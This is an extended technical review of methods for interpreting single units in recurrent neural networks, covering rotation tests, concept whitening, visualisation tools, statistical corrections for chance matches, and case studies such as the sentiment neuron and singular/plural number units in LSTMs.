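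*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls axes like these a privileged basis. It argues that applying an activation function makes the unit directions special and may make the network's features more likely to line up with them. It adds that a privileged basis doesn't guarantee this, and that features often don't line up.

Experiments on image networks support the first part of the argument. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) built activation functions that apply tanh along directions other than the unit axes, and trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images. The activations clustered around the new directions instead of the unit axes, which is good evidence that the activation function creates the preference for particular directions. But clustering near an axis doesn't show that the axis represents anything a person would recognise.

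Brown and colleagues tested whether retraining could compensate for rotating a trained network's axes. They took an image classifier with 92% accuracy, applied a random rotation to the values entering one layer's nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the later ones. They then repeated this for each following layer. Retraining couldn't undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had random weights.

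However, there are many good sets of axes. When Brown and colleagues paired up the units of two separately trained networks as well as possible, the match was poor, and at most widths it was worse than for two untrained networks. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), by contrast, reports that image networks trained from different starting weights match each other better in their own units than after a random rotation, and that the match gets gradually worse as the rotation grows. These findings are compatible if training favours unit axes over random ones but produces different features each time. A description of unit 12 would then apply to one trained network, and after retraining there may be no unit that fits it.

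### The rotation test

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) argued in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that single units are no more interpretable to a human reader than random directions in the same layer. They collected the images that gave the highest values for each unit or direction. In both cases, the images in a set seemed to share a theme, such as digits with a rounded stroke at the top. They concluded that the information lies in the space as a whole and not in individual units.

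They relied on looking at the top few images, which has the same weakness as judging GPT-4's neuron descriptions mainly on each neuron's strongest samples.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a count. They used images labelled with objects, parts, materials, colours, textures and scenes. Most labels marked exact pixels, but those for textures and scenes applied to the whole image. For each unit, they marked the regions where its value was among its highest 0.5%, then compared those regions with the area labelled as each concept. The score was the overlap divided by the area covered by either or both. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the score was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their area, but they found that other thresholds didn't change how networks ranked.

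They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, and counted again. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotated values were just as useful for classification, since the next layer could undo the rotation exactly. A later version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant drop in a second network.

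So single units in these networks are much more readable than random directions. The test doesn't show that they are the most readable directions, because a random rotation of 256 units mixes nearly all of them into every new axis, and hardly anyone would choose such axes. The count also ignores low values, as a unit's maximum activation does.

Bau and colleagues also found many fewer detectors in a network trained with batch normalisation. They suggested that batch normalisation "whitens" each layer and makes it easier for the axes to rotate during training. It standardises units without decorrelating them, so it is whitening only in a loose sense. More importantly, the effect arose during training, and computing z-scores from a finished network's states can't rotate the axes.

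### Evidence from recurrent networks

The image results may not carry over to RNNs, partly because of the activation function. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024) compares tanh and ReLU networks. All the tanh units became increasingly aligned with the direction that separates the classes, while only some of the ReLU units did and others came to distinguish inputs within a class. The paper's explanation is that a ReLU unit outputs zero for everything below its threshold, so different units learn from different inputs, whereas tanh treats high and low values symmetrically. A tanh classifier might therefore have many units that show the class and few that show anything more specific, much like the 100 overlapping units above.

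Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) provide the most direct test in recurrent networks in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They trained RNNs on 11 simple cognitive tasks and looked at two that have little in common: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. For each task, they tried to find a part of the hidden state that, when set to zero at every step, would ruin that task and spare the other. They measured success with an index that is near zero when the damage isn't selective.

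| How they divided the hidden state | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Into groups of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After the best rotation found | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After the best rotation and stretching found | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the network with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, the two tasks used fairly separate units. In the tanh network they didn't separate by unit at all, and even a search for a better grouping of units only reached 0.08, yet a rotation revealed a clear separation. Although tanh made the unit axes mathematically special, the network still spread both tasks across them. The comparison shows that an RNN can have separate parts that nobody would find by reading its units, but it covers only one pair of tasks and doesn't settle what would happen in a gated network such as an LSTM. Saha and colleagues found the rotation by training it on the correct answers to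 each task, since whitening alone would have left it undetermined.

Other work suggests that whitening can spoil units that were already readable. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) examines when a network gives each variable its own units, using experiments that include ReLU RNNs under constraints modelled on the brain. This depended on whether the variables' extreme values occurred in every combination, not on whether the variables were statistically independent. Units mixed the variables when those extreme combinations were removed, but not when the dependence between variables was changed and the combinations were kept.

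Two units can therefore each track a single variable even when the variables are correlated. Suppose one unit in a review classifier tracks complaints about length and another tracks sarcasm, with a correlation of 0.6 because long films attract sarcastic reviewers. ZCA whitening would subtract part of each unit from the other. For a review that complains about the length with an average amount of sarcasm, the "sarcasm" coordinate would be −0.40. The original units tracked their variables correctly, and the correlation between them came from the film reviews.

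### Choosing the rotation with labelled examples

If whitening leaves the rotation open, we can choose a rotation that aligns the axes with chosen concepts. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, do this inside the network with a module that replaces a batch normalisation layer. The module applies ZCA whitening, then an orthogonal matrix Q, which they learn from a separate set of example images for each concept.

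Let q_1, q_2 and so on be the new axes. For each concept j, the method averages the positions of that concept's examples along q_j, then looks for mutually perpendicular axes that maximize the sum of these averages. Training alternates between 20 batches on the main classification task, with Q fixed, and an update to Q on the concept examples. Later layers receive the rotated values, so the network learns to work in the new axes.

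Chen and colleagues added the module to four image classifiers that others had trained to recognise scenes, and trained each for one more pass through the data. Accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +0.2 percentage points. They also measured how similar the network's values were for images of different concepts, relative to images of the same concept. The average ratio fell from 0.94 to 0.35. Without whitening, adding a penalty for failing to tell the concepts apart lowered it only to 0.85. The new axes also generally picked out their concepts better than the best single unit of an ordinary network did.

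However, an axis labelled with a concept may not represent that concept. When Chen and colleagues put the module in an early layer, the images that scored highest on the "airplane" axis were mostly pale objects on blue backgrounds. The layer was too simple to represent airplanes, so the axis captured a colour pattern that often accompanies them.

Forcing the axes to be perpendicular is a problem when concepts overlap, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge with the example of "airplane" and "sky". If two concepts' average directions are equally strong and 20 degrees apart in the whitened space, each axis in the best perpendicular pair is 35 degrees from its concept's direction. In *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) relax this constraint for concepts in a hierarchy, such as apples and varieties of apple, by rewarding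 high scores on the child concepts' axes for examples of the parent concept. They tested the method on 9,173 images of agricultural products.

Both methods were built for image networks, but the calculation could be done on the stored states of an RNN classifier. A standard matrix factorisation would give the best Q directly, without retraining. The main danger is overfitting. In a whitened state with 300 coordinates, the average of 50 randomly chosen examples lies about 2.4 standard deviations from the centre by chance alone. An axis pointing at that average would make a meaningless "concept" look strongly represented in those 50 examples, and the effect would vanish on new ones. The concept axes therefore have to be tested on examples that were not used to choose them. Even a successful axis would be a direction the analyst chose in the hidden state, and the network's tanh and gates would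 still operate on the original units.

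## Inspecting one unit at a time

Each of the four usual ways to inspect an original unit can make it seem more interpretable than it is, whether its values are raw or z-scored.

### Coloured text and heatmaps

The simplest way to inspect a unit is to colour each word of a text by the unit's value at that step, much as Karpathy and colleagues did for LSTM cells. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) gives an example, with blue for negative values and red for positive ones, in which the colours vary with each word's position in the sentence.

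Readers may attribute each colour in a coloured text to the word it covers, but the hidden state also carries information from earlier words. In the toy review classifier, unit 1 is at −0.42 after "but", so "but" would look like a negative word even though it contributed nothing. Colouring by the change from the previous step avoids this, because unit 1 moved by only 0.04. A harder problem is that someone chose which unit and passage to show. If there are 500 units and the passage contains one quotation, a few units will probably rise near the opening quotation mark by coincidence.

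A heatmap shows all the units at once, with a row for each unit and a column for each time step. Strobelt and colleagues tried this in an early version of LSTMVis and dropped it. Colour conveys exact values poorly, the picture becomes unmanageable as units are added, and neighbouring rows look related although the order of the units means nothing. Sorting the rows by their values at the last step can make this worse, because even random numbers will then form a smooth gradient there. Strobelt and colleagues instead drew each unit as a line whose height gives the value, but still found more than 500 units hard to take in.

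Heatmaps of a few sequences are better for suggesting ideas than for testing them. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* plots a GRU's activations on three arithmetic expressions, and one cell appears to depend on the expression's length. But longer expressions also tend to contain more brackets, and three examples are too few to tell whether the cell depends on length or on the number of brackets.

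### The inputs at a unit's extremes

Another approach is to run the network over many sequences and list the places where a unit's activation is highest, with the surrounding text. *Sequential Interpretability* (2020), a review, describes a study of driving data in which the inputs that most strongly activated particular neurons included changes of speed and possible GPS failures. The review also warns that a single neuron's activation may not mean much. For a tanh unit, the list should also include the lowest activations.

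Hidden values in an RNN often linger, so a naive list of a unit's 20 highest steps may contain only near-duplicates from one review. It's better to take at most one step from each review. A unit that drifts, like the earlier one that rises by 0.02 with every word, would reach its highest values at the ends of the longest reviews, regardless of their content. Computing z-scores separately for each step removes that effect. It also helps to add some examples from the middle of the unit's range, because a description that fits only the extremes may cover very little of what the unit does.

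### Histograms split by class

A histogram uses every value, not just the extremes. For a classifier, we would plot each unit's value at the end of every review in two histograms, one for positive reviews and one for negative. If the two histograms barely overlap, the unit's value alone nearly determines the class.

In *Interpreting neurons in an LSTM network*, Galstyan and Khachatrian inspected individual neurons in a network that converts Armenian written in Latin letters back into Armenian script. The network labels every character instead of the whole sequence, using one LSTM that reads forwards and another that reads backwards, each with 228 cells. The Latin letter "t" can stand for three Armenian letters, one of which people usually write as "ts". Galstyan and Khachatrian took only the steps where the input was "t" and compared each neuron's values when the "ts" letter was the correct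 output with its values when it wasn't. Fixing the input was a good idea, because otherwise a neuron that merely responded to "t" could have looked informative.

They measured the difference with the Hellinger distance. This divides the neuron's range into 1,000 bins and computes

H = √(1 − Σ √(p_i q_i))

where p_i and q_i are the shares of values that fall into bin i in the two cases. The distance is 0 for identical histograms and 1 for histograms with no overlap. For most neurons the two histograms were similar, but a few differed sharply. The backward LSTM's neurons differed more than the forward LSTM's, which makes sense because only the backward LSTM has already read the "s" that follows.

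Neuron 70 of the forward LSTM takes part in several decisions. Its distance was 0.95 for deciding whether "s" should produce no letter of its own, 0.83 for one reading of "h", and 0.61 for one reading of "o". Galstyan and Khachatrian concluded that too many neurons take part in even the simplest decisions, and that most neurons take part in several.

These distances are hard to judge without knowing how large they would be by chance. Galstyan and Khachatrian left out letters with any outcome that occurred fewer than 300 times, because the measure worked poorly on small samples, but 300 values are still few for 1,000 bins. Two samples of 300 values drawn from the same uniform distribution over the bins would be about 0.86 apart, because most values would land in different bins. With 3,000 values each, the distance would be about 0.34. Real activations usually fall into fewer bins, so the error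 was probably smaller, but using fewer bins or comparing with shuffled labels would have been safer.

*SeqMaestro* (2026), which describes a tool for analysing nucleotide sequences, tests features with the AUC, which needs no bins. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example has a higher value than a randomly chosen negative one, and the test uses its distance from one half. This detects only features whose values tend to be higher in one class than in the other. A tanh unit that ends near 0 after positive reviews, and near −1 or 1 equally often after negative ones, has an AUC of one half even though its histograms don't overlap. The histograms are therefore worth looking at as well as the AUC.

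Z-scoring with one mean and standard deviation changes neither the AUC nor the Hellinger distance.

### LSTMVis: from a phrase to its units

Unlike the views so far, which start with a unit and help the user look for its meaning, LSTMVis lets the user start with a phrase and look for units. In one example, the user selects "a little prince" and sets a threshold of 0.3, and the tool finds the units whose values are at or above 0.3 at all three words. The user can also require the units to be below the threshold just before or after the phrase. The tool then searches the dataset for other stretches of text where many of the same units are on throughout. It shows the 50 best matches, ranked by the number of shared units, and breaks ties in favour of those with fewer extra units on.

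The search matters more than the first selection, because almost any phrase will select some units. Suppose a layer has 650 units, each above the threshold at 20% of words. If a unit's state at one word were independent of its state at the next, about five units would be on throughout a three-word phrase by chance. If a unit that is on has an 80% chance of staying on at the next word, about 83 would be. The selected units are therefore evidence only if the matching passages have something in common with the phrase.

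In a language model with two layers and 650 hidden units, Strobelt and colleagues selected the noun phrase "a very marked improvement" and searched for other phrases that activated similar sets of units. All the matches were noun phrases, though they began with different words. They then computed the set of active units for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated collection, and the two kinds largely separated when plotted along the principal components. These results are good evidence about sets of units, but not about any single unit. In text and biological data, they rarely found single units with a clear meaning, apart from a few for quotes, brackets and commas. In a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, however, some single units turned on at the start of a familiar progression and off when it resolved.

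LSTMVis misses tanh units that mark a phrase with low activations. Running it on z-scored activations, and then again with the signs reversed, would catch these units.

### RNNVis: from units to clusters

Ming and colleagues begin with the change in the hidden state at each word, Δh_t = h_t − h_(t−1). Since the hidden state starts at zero, the final state is the sum of these changes, so a class's score (ignoring the constant offset) is the sum of one contribution from each word. The change at a word is therefore a reasonable measure of the network's response to it.

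However, the same word can change a unit by different amounts. In the toy classifier, "wonderful" raises unit 1 by 0.95 after "slow but", by 0.76 as the first word of a review, and by only 0.18 after another "wonderful", because the unit is already close to its ceiling. Ming and colleagues' tool, RNNVis, therefore averages a word's effect on each unit over all the word's occurrences, and they call this average the expected response. For an LSTM, they measure the effect as the change in the cell state.

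The word lists described earlier come from these averages, but Ming and colleagues found the lists hard to use one at a time. Each word changed almost every unit, and each unit could respond strongly to many words. Explaining hundreds of units separately also did not show how they worked together. Ming and colleagues therefore arranged the responses in a table of words against units and used co-clustering to group both at once, so that each group of units was paired with a group of words it responded to.

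They tried this on a GRU with 50 units, which classified short Yelp reviews as positive or negative with 89% test accuracy. One group of units responded positively to words like "never" and "not", and the other to words like "love" and "awesome". Opposite sentiments also produced opposite signs in the same units. The expert using the tool, a co-author of the paper, noticed that "bad" and "worst" were missing from the negative words. The training data turned out to have about three positive reviews for every negative one. The model retrained on balanced data had 92% test accuracy, and the missing words appeared.

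That result is useful for improving a classifier. It is weaker evidence about how the network is organised, because the expert expected one group for each sentiment and asked for two groups. When asked for two groups, co-clustering will return two from any table, including one of random numbers.

### Matches that appear by chance

We could label the reviews with 50 properties, such as whether they mention the price, and test every unit against every property instead of looking for patterns by eye. With 512 units, that makes 25,600 tests. Even if no unit is related to any property, a 1% significance threshold will produce about 256 matches by chance. If we published only the ten strongest, their histograms would look convincing.

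Sellam and colleagues warn about this in *DeepBase*. Their speed tests paired 512 units with 190 hypotheses, which would give about 970 chance matches at the same threshold. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs, and found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions of the people in them. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, in which some principal components of the activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlate with sentiment at the 5% level. According to the paper, those correlations should disappear after a correction for multiple tests.

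The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 25,600 tests at 1%, each p-value would have to be below 0.0000004. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false matches among those reported. *SeqMaestro* also recommends reporting the number of matches alongside the number expected by chance. If 1,000 pairs pass at 1%, roughly 256 of them may be false, though the comparison doesn't identify which ones.

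### Shuffling whole sequences

All these corrections assume that each p-value is valid. For hidden states, it often isn't, because standard tests treat every time step as an independent observation. Suppose we have 1,000 reviews of 100 words each, and a unit barely changes within a review. The 100,000 values then amount to only about 1,000 independent observations. A correlation of 0.03 with the class looks more than nine standard errors from zero if we count every time step as an observation, but less than one if we count each review once.

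A permutation test can avoid this. We keep the hidden states fixed, shuffle the class labels among whole reviews, and recompute the statistic. We repeat this 1,000 times and count how often a shuffled result is at least as strong as the real one. Shuffling the labels of individual steps would break up the long runs that made the earlier test unreliable, repeating the original mistake.

Testing thousands of pairs this way takes many shuffles. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, and reaching the Bonferroni threshold above would take over 2.5 million. An option that needs fewer shuffles is to record the strongest result among all the pairs in each shuffle, and count a match in the unshuffled data as significant only if it is stronger than nearly all of these maxima. Because every shuffle keeps the correlations between units, a hundred near-copies of one unit don't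 make the test needlessly strict.

Some properties change within a text, such as whether a word is inside a quotation. *INTENSE* (Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in neurons recorded from freely moving mice. It shifts one recording relative to the other by a random amount, wrapping the end round to the start. This preserves the slow changes in both recordings but breaks their alignment. In a review classifier, it would also break any link with position. If quotations tend to come late and a unit's activation tends to rise through a review, the unit could pass the test without responding to quotations. Swapping whole label sequences between reviews of similar length would preserve the effect of position. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) points out that every way of shuffling makes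 its own assumptions about what "no relationship" means.

### New sequences and untrained networks

A match also has to hold on data that wasn't used to find it. Suppose we run the 25,600 tests on 200 reviews and no unit is related to any property. If the tests are independent, the strongest correlation will typically be about 0.3. On 200 new reviews, the same unit and property will usually have a correlation within 0.14 of zero. If we retest all 256 chance matches on the new reviews at the 1% threshold, about three will pass. Each review must fall entirely on one side of the split, since two steps from the same review are nearly the same observation.

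New data won't expose a wrong description if the right and wrong properties always occur together. To separate them, Sellam and colleagues change the input. For a unit that seems to detect conjunctions, they replace the "and" in "He watched Rick and Morty" with "or" in one test and "chicken" in another. If the description is right, "chicken" should change the unit's activation much more than "or" does. They tried the method on a small network, forcing some of its units during training to signal the fourth level of nested brackets. The swaps suggested that these units had instead learned to recognise the digit 4, which appears only at that level.

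Even a match that passes all these tests may have nothing to do with training. A random tanh unit sums the word vectors with random weights, so it will respond slightly more to some words than to others. With enough reviews, that will produce a statistically significant difference between the classes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends running the same analysis on a network with the same design and random weights. It also suggests resetting only part of the network. For an RNN, we could keep the trained word vectors and randomise the recurrent weights to see whether a match comes from the word vectors alone.

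Sellam and colleagues compared a trained English-to-German translation LSTM with an untrained one. Only the trained network had units that correlated strongly with grammatical properties. A classifier reading all 1,000 encoder units could detect full stops in both networks, so some information was available without training, but no single unit in the untrained network tracked it closely.

### Measuring saliency and selectivity

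A unit that strongly matches one property can also match many others. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) proposes separate measures of how strongly and how exclusively a neuron responds to a concept. A "grandmother cell" is a neuron that responds to only one concept.

They start from mutual information, which measures how much knowing a neuron's value reduces uncertainty about whether the concept is present. For each concept, they rank all N neurons by mutual information and take p, the fraction that score at least as high as the neuron in question. The saliency measure is

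surprisal = −log p

and selectivity is the neuron's surprisal for that concept divided by the sum of its surprisals for all C concepts. Suppose a unit ranks first of 512 for sentiment and exactly in the middle for four other properties. Its surprisals are 6.24 and four times 0.69, so its selectivity for sentiment is 0.69. With 49 other properties instead of four, it would be 0.16.

If neurons and concepts have no particular relationship, p is roughly uniform between 0 and 1, and the surprisals follow an exponential distribution. The chance of a selectivity of at least s is then

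(1 − s)^(C−1)

Knauer and Rodner take the smaller of this and p and multiply it by 2NC to correct for the number of tests. Under this rule, the surprisal can never be significant on its own, because even the top-ranked neuron has p = 1/N, which becomes 2C after the correction and is capped at 1. They acknowledge that selectivity effectively decides the result.

They applied the measures to TabPFN, a non-recurrent network that makes predictions from tables, using emergency department records and treating diagnostic codes as concepts. In each of four prediction tasks, they looked for the pair of neuron and concept that best balanced the two measures. The result was significant in two tasks. For predicting transfer to intensive care, one neuron had a selectivity of 0.73 for congenital conditions. For predicting hospital admission, another had a selectivity of 0.62 for transport accidents. Most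 neurons were neither salient nor selective, and none was close to being a grandmother cell.

I would not use the original version on a recurrent classifier without changes. Every property has a top-ranked unit, even when all units carry only noise. If 100 units carry the class equally well, their ranks are nearly arbitrary and most get a low surprisal. The test also assumes that neurons are independent of each other and that concepts are too. Finally, significance doesn't require much selectivity. With 512 units and 50 properties, 0.25 is enough, which leaves three quarters of the unit's total surprisal for other properties.

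*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) fixes several of these problems. It defines saliency as the mutual information itself, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and selectivity as a concept's share of the neuron's total. It replaces the formulas for chance results with a permutation test that keeps each example's labels together when shuffling, which preserves the relationships between concepts. To correct for multiple tests, it uses the maximum from each shuffle. On a newer version of TabPFN, under 1% of neurons were significantly salient and selective.

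This version would suit an RNN classifier. The input would be each review's hidden state at the last step and a table of each review's properties. Each shuffle would reassign whole rows of that table to different reviews. Z-scoring the units wouldn't change the true mutual information, since it only relabels each unit's values, but full whitening would.

The list of properties still has to be chosen carefully. If it includes positive sentiment, a high star rating and a recommendation to buy, a unit that tracks sentiment perfectly may get a selectivity of only about a third, because the three nearly always occur together. Pospelov and colleagues found the same problem in mice, where a neuron tuned to whether the animal is moving can also appear tuned to its speed. They check whether each variable is still related to the neuron's activity after accounting for the other. For the classifier,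 that would mean testing the unit's link to star ratings separately among positive and negative reviews.

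## Units with a readable meaning in networks that read text

The strongest cases for readable units come from language models, networks that learn to predict the next character or word of a text from what came before. A recurrent language model updates its hidden state in the same way as a recurrent classifier, but at every step its readout gives a probability to each possible next character or word. Its training data has no labels for sentiment or grammar, so if a unit tracks one of these, the network probably learned to store it because it helps with prediction.

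### Quotation marks, brackets and line lengths

Karpathy and colleagues trained vanilla RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and the source code of the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million). They coloured passages by the values of single cells in their best LSTMs. One cell tracked line length. Its value started high and fell slowly with each character until the next line break. Standardising each position in the line separately would mostly erase this pattern. Other cells were on inside quotation marks, inside comments in the code, or inside the brackets that follow "if", and one rose with the depth of the code's indentation. Most cells showed nothing so clear. Karpathy roughly estimated at the time that about 5% did something interesting and interpretable.

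Weights for a quotation cell are easy to write by hand. The forget gate stays close to 1 and the input gate close to 0, except at a quotation mark, where they swap. The candidate value is tanh(−5h), where h is the cell's previous output, and the output gate stays open. Each quotation mark then replaces the cell's value with one of the opposite sign, so a cell that is near −1 outside a quotation is near 1 inside it.

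Karpathy and colleagues wanted to know whether training finds weights like these. One of their passages shows a quotation cell that works over about 230 characters. Their training procedure sent error signals back through only 100 characters, so it couldn't directly teach a cell to remember a quotation mark for longer than that. They suggest that such cells learn from shorter quotations and then generalise. If nothing refreshes the value, the forget gate has to be extremely close to 1 to preserve it over 230 characters. At 0.99, only 10% of the value would be left, and at 0.999 about 79% would be.

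These pictures are better evidence than most coloured text. A random cell could easily dip at a few spaces by chance, but it is much less likely to stay on for exactly the length of a long quotation. Still, a few passages don't show how often the cell's activity matches the quotations over a whole book.

Karpathy and colleagues also compared their LSTMs with a model that predicts each character from the previous 20. The LSTMs predicted both texts better, and did particularly well on special characters that depend on distant text, such as closing brackets. So the network as a whole retains information from distant text. Because Karpathy and colleagues didn't switch off the cells in the pictures, the comparison doesn't show that the network gets this information from those cells.

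### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, reported a unit that could nearly replace a classifier. They trained a multiplicative LSTM, which learned faster than an ordinary LSTM in their tests, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network had one layer of 4,096 units and read the reviews one byte at a time, which is roughly one character in English text.

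They added a classifier only after this training had finished. For each labelled review, they took the LSTM's final cell values, applied tanh, and used the results as inputs to a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum turned into a probability. They fitted its weights by minimising

classification loss + λ Σ |w_j|

where w_j is the weight on unit j and λ sets the strength of the second term, called an L1 penalty. The penalty pushes on small weights as hard as on large ones, so the weights of units that add little end up at exactly zero. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), a blog post on the work, recounts that the classifier used surprisingly few units, which led the team to one that was highly predictive by itself.

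On film reviews from IMDB, the distribution of this "sentiment neuron's" final values had two peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A single cut-off labelled 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier with access to all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that this neuron held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. That would also explain why the classifier needed so few labels. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, 11 labelled examples were enough to match an earlier network trained on 6,920.

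The conclusion doesn't follow from the L1 result alone, partly because the penalty depends on the units' scales. Suppose two units carry the same information, but one has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other 0.05. The second needs a weight ten times as large to move the score equally far, so it incurs ten times the penalty, and the classifier will keep the first. Tanh limits the units' ranges but doesn't equalise their spreads, as z-scoring before the fit would. Even then, when several units carry nearly the same information, an L1 penalty often keeps one and drops the rest, so a weight of zero doesn't show that a unit is uninformative.

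Radford and colleagues also plotted the neuron's value through six reviews, drawn at random from 100 they chose for high contrast. They describe the value as a running estimate of the local sentiment. Words like "best" and "horrendous" moved it sharply, but it didn't respond only to single words. In a sentence saying that most of something "got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" has no sentiment of its own.

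Radford and colleagues tested what the neuron does by having the network write reviews with the neuron fixed at 1 or −1 throughout. At 1, the network produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!" At −1, every sampled review contained negative sentences, but some reviews also contained positive ones. Radford and colleagues suggest that the positive sentences may be due to the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

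These samples are evidence that the neuron affects what the network writes, which a histogram could not provide. However, there are only a few of them, with no count of how often the sentiment came out as intended and no comparison with fixing other units. They also concern writing the next character, not classifying a finished review.

They call it an open question why sentiment ended up in one unit, but suggest that the LSTM's cell-by-cell gates may have encouraged it.

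### Classifying without the sentiment neuron

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked how much the added classifier depended on the sentiment neuron. They took the network weights that Radford and colleagues had released and trained classifiers on all the units, on all except the sentiment neuron, and on the sentiment neuron alone.

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford sentences | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
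|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| All but the sentiment neuron | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Sentiment neuron alone | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

Removing the sentiment neuron never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points. The neuron alone came within a point of the accuracy of all the units on IMDB, where Radford and colleagues had measured it, but was at least three points behind on the other three datasets. On the Stanford sentences, it made 39% more errors than all the units did.

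Donnelly and Roegiest say that the neuron appears to hinder the classifier on the Stanford sentences, where accuracy rose by 0.11 points without it. That difference is too small to support the claim, since it would be about two sentences in a test set of 2,000. They also removed each of the other units in turn, and the best removal raised accuracy to 92.15%. But the best of 4,096 attempts will nearly always look like an improvement by chance. Removing several of these supposedly harmful units together did not raise accuracy substantially.

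Their experiment with random units is more persuasive. They drew 100 units at random, trained a classifier on them, and repeated this 1,000 times on the Stanford sentences. Most of the classifiers beat the sentiment neuron, whose accuracy fell in the lower tail of the results. A random set of 100 has only a 2.4% chance of including the sentiment neuron, so its presence can't explain why most of the classifiers did better. Some other single units nearly matched the sentiment neuron's accuracy.

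Each unit in such a set could be almost useless alone, as in any code that spreads information thinly across many units. Together, a hundred independent units with normally distributed values could match the neuron's 88.5% accuracy even if the best cut-off on each were right only 55% of the time. Real units carry overlapping information, so most would have to be somewhat more accurate.

Donnelly and Roegiest therefore show that the neuron is not necessary for classifying sentiment and does not contain almost all the information about it. But its value alone still labels between 84% and 92% of reviews correctly. They also trained a new copy of the network and again found a strongly predictive unit, but with the signs reversed. Networks of this kind therefore seem to develop such a unit fairly reliably, but whether a high value means "positive" has to be checked in each one.

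Their results also don't show how much the LSTM itself relies on the neuron. They removed it from the classifier's inputs, but the LSTM still used it while reading each review. Since every unit can influence the others at the next step, some of the sentiment in the remaining units may have passed through the neuron first. To rule this out, one would have to hold the neuron's value constant while the network reads, then train the classifier on the resulting states.

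In their last experiment, they added a word to the end of each test review. Adding "Wonderful" reduced the accuracy of the classifier using all the units from 91.8% to 52.2% on the Stanford sentences. Adding "Terrible" reduced it to 72.2%. One extra word hardly changed accuracy on IMDB's much longer reviews, but ten copies of "Wonderful" reduced it to 50.3%, which suggests that the classifier was labeling nearly everything positive.

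The classifier read all 4,096 final values, so the sentiment neuron may not be responsible for this failure. Still, the failure fits the description of the neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment, which should change when a text ends on a strong word. Radford and colleagues had already suspected that the network concentrates on the last few sentences of long documents. Some of these cases may not be mistakes, because a person might well change their mind about a short review that ends with "Terrible".

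When Donnelly and Roegiest averaged each unit's values over the whole text instead of taking its final value, the added words made little difference. But the averages were less accurate on ordinary short reviews, with 88.0% accuracy on the Stanford sentences. Their retrained network still had a predictive unit after averaging, but more of the other units also received large weights. So how important a unit looks can depend on how we summarise its values over a sequence.

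More recent work on language models, most of them not recurrent, gives some support to both sides. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that a single direction in a model's activations mostly captures sentiment, with positive at one end and negative at the other. A direction generally combines many units, and the sentiment neuron may be a case where the direction happens to lie close to a single unit. Arora and colleagues, however, report that some neurons in language models can be used to describe the models' computations about as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders can.

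### Two units for singular and plural

The case for readable units is stronger in grammar. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb has to agree with "boys", although "car" is closer. To predict the verb correctly, a network must therefore retain whether the subject is singular or plural while it reads another noun. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* traces how this happens in an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. The researchers gave the network the beginning of a sentence and checked whether "greet" or "greets" got the higher probability. They then repeated the test for each of the 1,300 units, with that unit fixed at zero.

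Two units had a far larger effect than the others. One mattered only when the subject was plural, and the other only when it was singular. In the table below, "little change" means a drop of less than 10%.

| Start of the sentence | All units working | Plural unit at zero | Singular unit at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys | 100% | little change | little change |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |
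| The boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |

The gates of these units show how they preserve the subject's grammatical number until the verb. When a singular subject arrives, the singular unit's input gate opens and the cell stores a value below −1. The input gate then mostly closes and the forget gate stays near 1, so the second noun can't overwrite the value. Just before the verb, the output gate opens and the value reaches the readout. The plural unit does the same for plural subjects. Its value for them is also negative, so a list of its highest activations would miss them.

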